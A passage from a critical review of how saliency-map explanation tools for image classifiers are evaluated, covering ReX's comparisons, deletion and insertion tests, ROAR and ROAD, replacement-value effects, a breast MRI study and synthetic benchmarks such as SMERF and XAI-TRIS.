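Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), a separate team, raise the same objection in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*. They show a picture that a model classifies correctly from the marked region alone and also from everything except that region, so the deletion score is poor even though the map has found a valid explanation. Part of the new score they propose is the model's accuracy on the marked pixels minus its accuracy on the unmarked ones, from which they subtract the share of the picture that the map marks. In their own example, though, the model is right on both parts, so the difference in accuracy is zero. To do well on that difference, a map has to mark every explanation, whereas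 a ReX explanation is a single small set. The two teams agree about the fault in the deletion score but would disagree about the ideal map of the starfish. Singh and colleagues also have a stake in how maps are scored, since they trained a tool to maximise their score.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) deals with redundancy by removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. If the map is good, the model's performance should then hold up for as long as possible, however many explanations the picture contains. With the same replacement value, this test produces the same altered pictures as the insertion test in reverse order, and therefore the same area, so the ReX paper in effect already reports this result. The weakness of both tests is that a map can do well by finding only one of the starfish's four explanations.

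### Explanation size and the shared extraction step

A saliency map gives every pixel a score, so its size depends on where it is cut off. Chockler and colleagues say they apply ReX's own extraction step to every map because none of ReX's rivals computes a minimal sufficient set. This makes the sizes comparable, but only on the task ReX was designed for. GradientSHAP, for example, divides the credit for the network's confidence among the pixels, and the top few per cent need not be enough to produce the label.

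Tools that don't look for sufficient sets can still do well under the extraction step. Grad-CAM is one, and it comes second on ResNet50 and close behind ReX on ConvNext. But the step may favour smooth maps. On ConvNext, Integrated Gradients needs 34.1% of the picture, while NoiseTunnel, which averages the same tool's maps over noisy copies, needs 11.2%. When the top pixels are scattered, the step starts by showing the network isolated specks, and it may need many of them to form a recognisable shape. Some of ReX's lead over the gradient tools could come from this.

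ReX's lead over Grad-CAM is small in absolute terms. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, ReX's 3.3% is about 1,660 pixels, or a square with sides of 41 pixels, while Grad-CAM's 4.9% is a square with sides of 50. The early preprint argued that ReX's explanations are so small that shrinking them further would be meaningless. If so, it can't matter much that they are slightly smaller than Grad-CAM's.

Very small explanations can also be fragile. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug", and a small set of its pixels that is enough to produce the same label. Revealing a few more pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changes the label to "eft", a young newt. The extraction step stops before this happens and records the small set as the explanation. In the washbasin photograph, the small set restores the label at a confidence of 0.04, but matching the original 0.6 with a set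 that is also necessary for the label took 82% of the picture. Kelly and Chockler therefore define stricter explanations, which must reach a chosen confidence and whose removal must change the label, but the size comparison in the ReX paper requires only that an explanation produce the same label.

Size depends heavily on the network as well. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX with the same settings on 15 networks. The average size ranged from 5% of the picture for one ConvNext model to 25% for an Inception model. They point out that almost every masked picture differs from what the networks saw in training, and suggest that size indicates how well a network copes with such pictures. In the early ReX preprint, the authors objected to the deletion score because it measures the quality of the model and not of the explanation.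 Size is open to the same objection, but comparing tools on one network and one set of pictures holds these influences constant, which weakens the objection to both measures.

### A nearly random map in the obstruction test

On ResNet50, 0.974 of ReX's average explanation lies outside the obstruction. KernelSHAP comes second with 0.919, although it has the largest explanations and the lowest insertion score there. It would be strange for the tool worst at finding the evidence to be second best at avoiding irrelevant pixels.

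The probable explanation is chance. If an obstruction covers 8% of a picture, a random selection of pixels will have about 8% of its pixels on the obstruction and 92% outside it, whether the selection is large or small. The authors don't describe KernelSHAP's maps as random, so this is an inference, but their numbers fit it well:

- KernelSHAP scores about 0.919 on all three networks, even though its explanations cover 38% of the picture with ConvNext and 52% with ViT.
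- Its insertion and deletion scores are almost equal, at 0.468 each for the Photobombing pictures with ConvNext. A random ranking has this property because showing a random 30% of the pixels has the same effect on average as removing a random 70%.
- On ECSSD, the share of its explanation inside the object's outline is 0.247 with both ConvNext and ViT. Random maps would produce this if the objects fill about a quarter of the average picture.

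Chockler and colleagues take KernelSHAP's poor results as a sign that the method doesn't suit images, but its configuration may also be the cause. If every pixel is a separate feature, KernelSHAP's regression has to estimate about 50,000 coefficients, too many for any ordinary number of samples. LIME groups pixels into superpixels, so it has far fewer coefficients to estimate. KernelSHAP's results might have been much closer to LIME's if it had used the same superpixels.

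If KernelSHAP's maps are random, they happen to provide the comparison with chance that was missing in 2021. About 8.1% of a random explanation would then fall on the obstruction, compared with 2.6% of ReX's, so ReX would do about three times better than chance. This is stronger evidence than the 2021 result because the measure is a share of the explanation, which gives small explanations no built-in advantage.

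Several rivals do worse than chance. With ConvNext, 13% of Grad-CAM's explanation and about 10% of LIME's and RISE's lie on the obstruction. These tools may be wrongly marking the obstruction as evidence, but the overlap could also be due to its position. The obstruction was meant to hide part of the object, so a map concentrated on the object is more likely to touch it than one scattered over the whole picture. Random patches placed near the object would be a better comparison than random pixels.

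In the early preprint, LIME and RISE beat ReX by overlapping the obstruction slightly less (0.004 and 0.005, against 0.01 for ReX). ReX's settings changed between the versions, and the overlap measure seems to have changed too, so it is hard to tell why ReX came first in the later one.

### Default settings as a policy

Chockler and colleagues ran all tools at their default settings. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023), the team's earlier comparison on brain scans, gives the reasons for this policy. Searching every tool's settings exhaustively would be impractical, settings tuned to one model and dataset might fail on another, and most clinicians wouldn't know which values to choose. These reasons are sensible if the aim is to find which tool works best without tuning, but weaker if it is to find the best method, because a good method can have bad defaults.

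Blake and colleagues tested the tools on 1,252 scans in which a network had correctly detected a tumour. They compared each explanation with a radiologist's outline using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. ReX scored 0.42, Grad-CAM 0.33, SHAP 0.27, LIME 0.16 and RISE 0.10. On a single scan, a Dice coefficient of 0.42 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.27, so even ReX matched the outlines only loosely. A closer match might not have explained the network more faithfully. The team noticed that the network treated eyeballs as signs of cancer, and a tool that showed this accurately would score lower.

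RISE's last place shows how default settings can hurt a tool's score. Its masks covered only about 10% of each scan, and 77% of the masked scans kept the tumour label, so RISE had too few scans that lost the label to work from. The random masks also almost never covered the front of the head, so RISE often marked that area as important. Blake and colleagues diagnosed both problems and said that another random seed would probably change the second. A user who noticed them could enlarge the masks and try again, but under the default policy the poor score stands. The only exception to the policy was a budget of 2,000 altered scans for the tools that allowed one. For RISE, the team chose this number to match ReX's average workload.

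They also introduced the penalised Dice coefficient, which averages the ordinary Dice coefficient with scores for distance and relative size. If an explanation has several separate areas, the measure takes the mean over them. ReX leads Grad-CAM by 0.14 on this measure, compared with 0.09 on the ordinary Dice coefficient. The treatment of separate areas may account for part of the increase, because ReX averaged 1.5 areas per explanation and Grad-CAM averaged 9. ReX searched for its explanations with a square that starts at the map's peak and grows or moves until the label returns, which tends to keep the pixels together, whereas Grad-CAM's explanations came from adding pixels in ranked order. The ordinary Dice coefficient is therefore the safer basis for comparison.

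Default settings can favour a team's own tool. ReX's developers chose its defaults after years of work with ImageNet and Photobombing pictures. CET used 50 starting divisions, the early ReX preprint 30 and the published paper 20. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, CET stopped dividing blocks at a height or width of about 22, whereas ReX continues until a block contains fewer than ten pixels. These changes may simply be improvements, but they gave ReX's developers opportunities to adapt it to the test pictures, and KernelSHAP's developers had no such opportunities. Running ReX with the same settings on three networks and four sets of pictures makes it less likely that its lead in size depends on one lucky combination, but this only partly reduces the threat from an overfitted configuration.

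Grad-CAM doesn't fit the policy at all, because the user has to choose a layer. The authors gave this as a reason for leaving it out of the early preprint. In the published results for ViT, Grad-CAM's explanations cover 60% of the average Photobombing picture, more than KernelSHAP's 52%. An unsuitable layer could be the cause, as with Grad-CAM's zero in the panda test of 2020.

### Rivals gained and lost since 2021

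The threat from missing rivals has shrunk the most of the three. The tables now include LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which were all missing in 2021. Adding them was worthwhile because Grad-CAM was the closest competitor on explanation size for two of the networks.

But the 2026 comparison no longer includes Extremal or the original DeepCover. DeepCover beat CET in the 2021 preprint's panda test, which the 2026 experiments also leave out, so the paper doesn't show whether ReX now beats its predecessor on that test. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test every available method, and say they chose leading ones from a software library called Captum. That might explain why Extremal is missing, since the team had previously run it from TorchRay, but it doesn't explain the absence of DeepCover, which the team wrote itself.

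The threat from proxy metrics has hardly shrunk. VOC and ECSSD add object outlines, but these don't show which pixels the networks used. In the early preprint, the authors called a measure suitable if it is meaningful and its results "match our intuition". By that standard they accepted size, insertion and overlap with the obstruction, and rejected deletion. A team that has spent years developing a tool around small sufficient sets is likely to find such sets intuitive, so its intuition isn't an independent check on the measures that favour ReX.

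## The deletion test: how the replacement value changes the ranking

A picture can have several explanations, which is one reason to distrust the deletion score. An older reason is that deleting pixels produces pictures unlike any in the classifier's training data, with thousands of grey or black pixels scattered over them. If confidence falls as pixels are deleted, those pixels may have held the evidence for the label, or the network may just handle unfamiliar inputs badly.

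Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. They took ResNet-50, which labels 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every photograph with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of what a network needs to name the object, and missing information can explain only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost.

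### ROAR: remove the pixels and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built this retraining into a benchmark called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. They compute a saliency map for every training and test picture, then replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. For each level, they train five new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures and average their accuracy on the altered test pictures. A tool scores better when this accuracy is lower, because its top pixels apparently held information that the new networks couldn't get from the remaining pixels.

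They ran this on ImageNet and on photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and food (Food-101). They also included two rankings that ignore the model, one random and one from an edge filter. A tool that can't beat these has shown nothing about the model. The table gives some of the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
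| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41% |

Three well-known tools did worse than chance, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute 15 gradient maps from noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores and averages them, while VarGrad takes their variance.

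Hooker and colleagues write that the three simple tools lost to the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of pixel removal. Their full results contain small exceptions. With 10% of the pixels removed, guided backpropagation beat the random ranking on all three datasets. On Birdsnap, for example, it scored 58.47% against 60.11% for the random ranking, where lower is better.

The poor results also depend on how the evaluators turned scores into a ranking. These tools give negative scores to pixels that count against the label, so a ranking from highest to lowest puts the most strongly negative pixels last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, so that only their size mattered, all three tools did slightly better than chance. The worse-than-random result therefore applies to one configuration of each tool.

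### The retrained network is a different network

ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks rather than that of the network the maps explain, a weakness that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR therefore mainly indicates how well a tool finds the key features of a dataset. Suppose a classifier detects cows by the grass around them, and an accurate map highlights that grass. Once the evaluator removes the grass, a new network can learn to recognise the cow itself, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score.

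Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR with an experiment on artificial data. They generated examples with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, but when they did, it held until all 12 were gone. They take this as proof that ROAR had detected a bad ranking.

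But the original model did rely on those 12 features. All 16 contained a shared source of noise, and a linear model can use one feature to cancel the noise in another. For example, if x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone, the best model computes x₁ − x₂. On its own, x₂ contains no information about the signal, yet removing it ruins the model's answers. In the experiment, a new model could cancel the noise using only the four informative features, so retraining hid the original model's dependence on the other 12. At least part of the fall without retraining therefore came from removing features the original model used.

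The other half of the defence is that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a large drop is a poor measure of the map's quality. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, they compared two ways of removing pixels without looking at the model. With half of each picture removed, the retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so scattered holes leave the bird recognisable, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

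They then blurred the maps of existing tools before running ROAR. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't make a map more faithful. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours improved it in 74.

This casts doubt on the most striking result in the ROAR paper. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the other tools removed pixels all over the picture. Some of these two tools' large lead may come from removing compact regions. The lowest accuracy any tool reached on Birdsnap with 90% of pixels removed was 5.2%, almost the same as the random rectangle's 5.3% on CUB-200. The datasets and training differ, so the match proves nothing, but a random rectangle should have been among the controls.

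### ROAD: fill the holes so that they are hard to see

Retraining adds another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map covers the object, so deleting the pixels it marks leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network uses the hole's position to classify the picture, so accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

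One experiment tested how much the positions of the removed pixels reveal about an image's class. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network only on masks, which show whether each pixel was removed or kept and contain no colours. With one saliency tool's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

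Their analysis splits the information that remains after removal into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered picture, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The left side largely determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to work out from the altered picture. With one fixed replacement colour, the mask is easy to work out, so the third term is close to zero and the second is not cancelled.

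Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes with values that blend in. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't detect the holes from their exact averages.

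The main evidence for this filling is that it makes rankings more consistent. A good tool should do well whether the evaluator removes the most important or the least important pixels first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rankings of eight tools under the two orders were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies had been the worst of four variants in one order and the best in the other, but it came first in both with the new filling.

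The new filling also made retraining almost redundant. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.15 with a fixed colour and 0.84 with the new filling. When the least important pixels were removed first, it was 0.94 with the new filling. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for RemOve And Debias. Evaluating one tool took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also avoids the main objection to ROAR because it tests the network that the maps explain.

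Better agreement between removal orders makes ROAD more reliable, but both orders can share a bias. Song and colleagues found that blurring also helped in ROAD, in 78 of 81 comparisons with the Gaussian blur. The way ROAD fills in removed pixels may be responsible. An isolated missing pixel is easy to restore from its neighbours, so removing the scattered pixels that a tool marks hardly changes the picture, however important they are, whereas removing a solid patch leaves a smooth smear where the object was.

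*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the network to handle missing pixels before the test, rather than retraining it from scratch for every tool. This should take less compute, but the fine-tuned network is again not quite the one that the maps explain.

### A reversal in a model with two pixels

The replacement value can reverse a ranking even in a model that has no trouble with strange inputs, so those inputs can't be the whole problem. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Back to the Baseline* with linear models, which multiply each pixel by a fixed weight and add up the results.

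Suppose a picture has two pixels with brightness a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the model computes f = 2a + b. The model outputs 1.8 for the intact picture. The deletion test favours the map whose first deletion lowers the output more.

| Replacement value | Output with a replaced | Output with b replaced | Better first deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.8 | 1.0 | a |
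| Grey (0.5) | 1.8 | 1.5 | b |
| White (1) | 2.8 | 2.0 | b |

Grey has no effect on a because a already has that brightness. In general, replacing a pixel of brightness x and weight w with the value r lowers the output by w(x − r). That is 1 − 2r for a and 0.8 − r for b, so a is the better first deletion only if r is below 0.2, and even a fairly dark grey reverses the order. We know everything about this model, so the reversal isn't a measurement error. It happens because the test measures how the picture differs from one filled with the replacement value, and black and grey give different comparisons.

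The ranking from Integrated Gradients also depends on a chosen value, its starting point. Starting from black, it scores a at 1.0 and b at 0.8, which is the best order for a deletion test that uses black as the replacement. Starting from grey, it scores a at 0 and b at 0.3, which is the best order for a test that uses grey. An evaluator who uses black as both the starting point and the replacement therefore favours Integrated Gradients.

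In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) compare variants of Integrated Gradients. They replace removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour so that the test doesn't match the usual black starting image. This may favour their own variant, which averages over starting images of random noise centred on mid-grey, because the mean colour of ordinary photographs is usually close to mid-grey too. In a linear model, averaging over those starting images would give nearly the best order for removing pixels in their test.

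Picard and colleagues prove that with black replacement, four tools produce the best possible deletion order for a linear model: Integrated Gradients started from black, RISE, the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value, and a tool that covers one pixel at a time. All four rank pixels by weight times brightness. According to a second proposition, if the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, the best tools are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Both rank pixels by weight alone.

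The second proposition has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the average output. In the example, the average output is 2.8 after adding noise to a and 2.3 after adding it to b. Starting with the smallest weight therefore gives the lowest deletion score, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. If the noise averaged zero, the expected output would never change and every order would tie. The broader point still holds, because the best order under this noise depends only on the weights, while the best order when pixels are replaced with black also depends on each pixel's brightness.

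### Eleven replacement values on real photographs

Picard and colleagues dated their paper June 2024 and posted it in December 2025. Their main experiment scored more than 15 saliency tools on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50. They used eleven replacement values across the study:

- single colours, namely black, a random colour, the average or median colour of the dataset, and the average colour of the picture itself
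- two kinds of random noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area
- two kinds of scrambling, which break the picture into waves and shuffle either their strengths or their positions

The ranking of the tools by deletion score changed so much with the replacement value that Picard and colleagues call the score unreliable for comparing tools. This ranking was just as unstable on a vision transformer. The ranking by insertion score was much steadier on ResNet50 and somewhat less steady on the transformer.

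To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unnatural each altered picture was to the network, using the distance between the network's internal response to that picture and its closest response to a training picture. Pictures still fairly close to the training data account for 80% of the deletion score, whereas unnatural ones account for 80% of the insertion score. They argue that insertion, which begins with nothing but replacement values, mainly rewards tools that bring the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps, whatever the replacement value. The steady ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles nearly blank pictures.

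The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a deletion test, area accumulates mostly at the beginning, because confidence is high while the picture is almost intact. But a ranking depends on the differences between the tools' curves, which need not occur where most of the area lies. The conclusion is probably right, since insertion curves do tend to separate early, when most of the picture is still missing. Measuring the differences between tools at each step would have supported it more directly.

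### Removing information without making the picture strange

Picard and colleagues want a replacement value that removes information and leaves the picture natural. They measure removal by how far the network's raw class scores shrink, and naturalness by the distance to the nearest training picture. None of the usual replacement values did well on both. Those that removed more information also moved the picture further from the training data. The network also confidently assigned a class to pictures made up entirely of some of these values, so it did not treat them as empty.

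An image generator could fill each hole with something plausible, but Picard and colleagues explain why this can go wrong. They use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An accurate map marks the snow, but the generator fills the hole with more snow to match the surroundings. This restores the evidence, so the accurate map appears to have found nothing. In another example, one map marked random pixels and another marked a coherent region, but the generator restored much the same content in both cases, so the two maps would get similar deletion scores.

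They conclude that the replacement should depend on the network but not on the picture. Their remedy is to search for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, so that the final class scores come only from the constants in the last layer. The search keeps the strengths of the image's waves at the average for natural photographs and adjusts only their positions. Formally, it looks for the positions φ that minimise

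‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²

where r holds the fixed strengths, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image and f_ℓ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. The evaluator then uses pixels from this image to fill the holes. By the two measures, it offers a better compromise than the usual replacement values.

This is a sensible definition of "nothing" for a given network, but an image that is empty as a whole may not be empty when the evaluator pastes pieces of it into a photograph, which creates edges between the two. Picard and colleagues concede that the search may also fail to find the best image. And a better compromise doesn't show that the resulting ranking of tools is correct, which would require pictures for which somebody knows what the network used.

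### How often the order changes

Some evaluators subtract the deletion score from the insertion score (higher is better), hoping the difference will be more stable. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 tools and 10 replacement values and found that the ranking still changed. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for the same measure on a ConvNeXt network.

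| Tool | Blur | Black | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.261 | 0.466 | 0.429 |
| RISE | 0.198 | 0.267 | 0.266 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.191 | 0.138 |

The order is the same in every column, but there are only three tools and their scores are far apart. RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur, so a fourth tool with scores between theirs could easily have changed places with one of them. Ra-NEM is a network that Møller and colleagues developed and trained to maximise this kind of score, using noise, black and blur as replacements, so its first place in all three columns may show little more than that the training worked.

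The ranking was much less stable in Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024). *From Flexibility to Manipulation* compared layer-wise relevance propagation, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP on handwritten digits, using a score for which lower is better. With random noise as the replacement, layer-wise relevance propagation came last with 25.19, behind KernelSHAP (23.94) and the gradient (20.23). With blur, it came first with 19.31, ahead of the gradient (22.96) and KernelSHAP (24.87). Both replacements are common in the literature, so a reader would have no reason to object to either.

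Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this freedom by searching all the accepted settings for the one that maximises a favoured tool's score minus its rivals' scores, then reporting only that setting. They suggest ranking the tools under many settings and combining the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but somebody still has to choose which settings to include, and several similar replacement values could outweigh a better one.

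### Seven tools on breast scans

Choosing a replacement value is especially difficult in medical imaging, where black may be a normal part of the picture. Poolpol and colleagues studied this choice in September 2026 using 1,022 magnetic resonance scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Their classifier, a vision transformer, processes each scan as a series of slices and divides every slice into patches. It classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly.

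They removed patches in steps of 5%, using four methods. Two replaced patches with extreme values, a "black" and a "white" far outside the range of intensities in the scans. The third used the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes a patch from the transformer's calculation, so it needs no replacement value. The table gives the deletion scores for some of the tools. Gradient Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with the network's internal activity, as Grad-CAM does.

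| Ranking of the patches | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the kind of removal. The table supports a milder statement. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM take the top two places in every column, and their confidence intervals overlap each time. HiResCAM is always the lowest of the tools shown. (The result for another tool, GMAR, is uncertain, because the paper gives its score under attention masking as 0.412 in one place and 0.445 in another.)

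The kind of removal matters more for the gap between the tools and chance. With black patches, the random ranking scores 0.355 and the best tool 0.346, so the test barely separates them. With attention masking, the random ranking scores 0.512 and the two best tools 0.336. The gap with black patches is probably small because a few of them are enough to break the classifier. If its output no longer depended on the scan, its average confidence over the three classes would be one third, because the three confidences add up to 1. All the scores in the black column are close to that.

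Poolpol and colleagues therefore recommend attention masking for transformers as the most principled way to remove a patch. Filling the patch with the lowest intensity in the scan worked almost as well, with a gap of 0.153 between the random ranking and Grad-CAM, compared with 0.176 for attention masking. This method is useful for convolutional networks, which have no attention to mask. A test can't rank the tools if a random ranking does as well as any of them, though a wide gap doesn't prove that the order of the tools is right.

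Poolpol and colleagues also warn that the tools don't all explain the same thing. Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class, whereas tools that show only the transformer's attention produce one map for the whole scan. A test that tracks the confidence in one class favours tools that produce a map for that class. To measure the effect, they averaged the maps of class-specific tools over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind the 0.407 of a simple map of the last layer's attention. They recommend comparing the two families separately. Averaging may be unfair to Grad-CAM, and they don't claim that it is the best way to make the families comparable. But if a table mixed the families without comment, readers would attribute to Grad-CAM's method an advantage that comes partly from using the class.

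They also advise testing maps on the model before interpreting them clinically, because a map's appearance is a poor guide to its score. In malignant cases, most of the class-specific tools highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed widely. In scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced noticeably different maps, although their overall deletion scores were the same. Those scores alone would give a radiologist no basis for choosing between the two maps.

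## Tests where the relevant features are known in advance

Researchers can know the relevant features in advance by building the test themselves. The red panda test of 2020 did this only partly, because its creators controlled the pictures but not the networks. To know which features a model uses, a researcher also has to control the model, either by training it on pictures in which only certain features predict the label or by writing it by hand.

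The easiest model to write is a list of rules. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that such a model has no gradients or internal activations, so it can only test tools that work from inputs and outputs alone. SMERF, XAI-TRIS and XAI-Units use neural networks, so they can also test gradient tools.

### SMERF: training pictures that force a rule on the network

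*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a set of tests in which the training data largely determine which features the network uses. Each picture has a black background of 64 × 64 pixels and up to three white objects in random positions: a letter, a 10 × 10 pixel box and a 4 × 4 pixel box. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues choose a rule that gives each combination a label, then train a convolutional network on the labelled pictures.

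Under one rule, the label is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise. The researchers test the trained network on new pictures of every combination of boxes and letters, and its accuracy is close to perfect. Some combinations differ in only one object, and comparing the network's answers on these shows that removing a box changes the label it predicts but changing the letter doesn't. On a picture with both boxes and an A, a good saliency map should therefore mark the boxes and not the letter.

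Two of the seven rules depend on a single object, and Kim and colleagues call these simple. The other five are complex. Under one of them, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

They ran ten well-known tools, some in several versions, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a neutral input. Their main score is the share of a map's total that falls on the relevant objects. A share above 0.5 counts as a success, and a map fails if the irrelevant objects get more than the relevant ones. The 0.5 threshold is far above chance, since a random map would put about 2.4% of its total on the large box and 0.4% on the small one. The success rates cover only combinations that contain both relevant and irrelevant objects, because a map that marked everything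 white would get a perfect score on a picture with only a relevant object.

Under the simple rules, most tools on average put more than half of their total on the right object. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and two older gradient tools did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination under both simple rules. Whenever the picture contained an irrelevant object, every tool moved some of its total to that object, although the network did not use it.

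The complex rules were much harder. Only a version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every combination under any of them, and it did so only under the two-box rule. Integrated Gradients, one of the best tools in the study, marked nearly every object whichever rule the network followed. A user who saw only its maps couldn't have told whether the network needed both boxes or just the letter.

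SMERF can't score evidence that is the absence of an object. If the network answers 0 because the small box is missing, there are no pixels to mark. Kim and colleagues therefore list no object as the right answer for nine of the twelve combinations under the two-box rule.

### XAI-TRIS: the right answer comes from the data

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid shapes made of four blocks, like the pieces in Tetris, in pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. One piece looks like a T and the other like an L. They built four problems:

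- LIN: a T near the top left means one class, and an L near the bottom right means the other. The piece is added to the background.
- MULT: the layout is the same, but the piece multiplies the brightness of the background.
- RIGID: the T or L can be anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- XOR: both pieces are always present in fixed places. In one class they are both bright or both dark, and in the other class one is bright and one is dark.

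LIN is the only one of the four problems that a linear model can solve. Each problem comes with three backgrounds: white noise, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and greyscale ImageNet photographs. This gives twelve datasets of 40,000 pictures each. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on every dataset, and a linear model on LIN only. They raised the strength of the pieces until average accuracy reached at least 80%, then ran sixteen tools and four rankings that don't use the model.

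The right answer is the set of pixels the pieces occupy. In LIN and MULT it also includes the empty spot where the other piece would have been, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. The fixed positions make it possible to handle absence better than SMERF does.

One of their scores is again the share of a map's total that falls on the right pixels. Another uses the earth mover's distance, which also accounts for how far away the rest is. It is the least work needed to move the whole map onto the right pixels, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Clark and colleagues divide this by the longest distance in the picture, about 89 pixels, and subtract the result from 1. A map whose entire total lies nine pixels from where it should be scores about 0.9.

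No tool was best overall. Results varied widely with the problem and the network, even between two networks that were about equally accurate. Most tools did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. On RIGID and XOR with smoothed noise, a simple edge filter, which does not use the model, beat nearly all the tools.

Clark and colleagues blame the drop on misleading pixels in the smoothed background, but the weight of the piece also differs between the datasets. In RIGID, it was 0.575 against white noise and 0.375 against smoothed noise. In MULT, it was 0.64 and 0.04. XOR gives the cleanest comparison because the weight was 0.1 in both cases. Smoothing also removes edges from the background, so the edge filter detects little except the pieces.

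A larger weakness is that the right answer comes from how the pictures were made, and a network may need only part of it. In LIN, a network could check for a T in the top left corner without using the bottom right. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this. The share of the total is a fair score in such cases because it doesn't penalise a map for marking only some of the right pixels. SMERF's checks on the trained network give firmer evidence of which objects it used.

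### XAI-Units: networks written by hand

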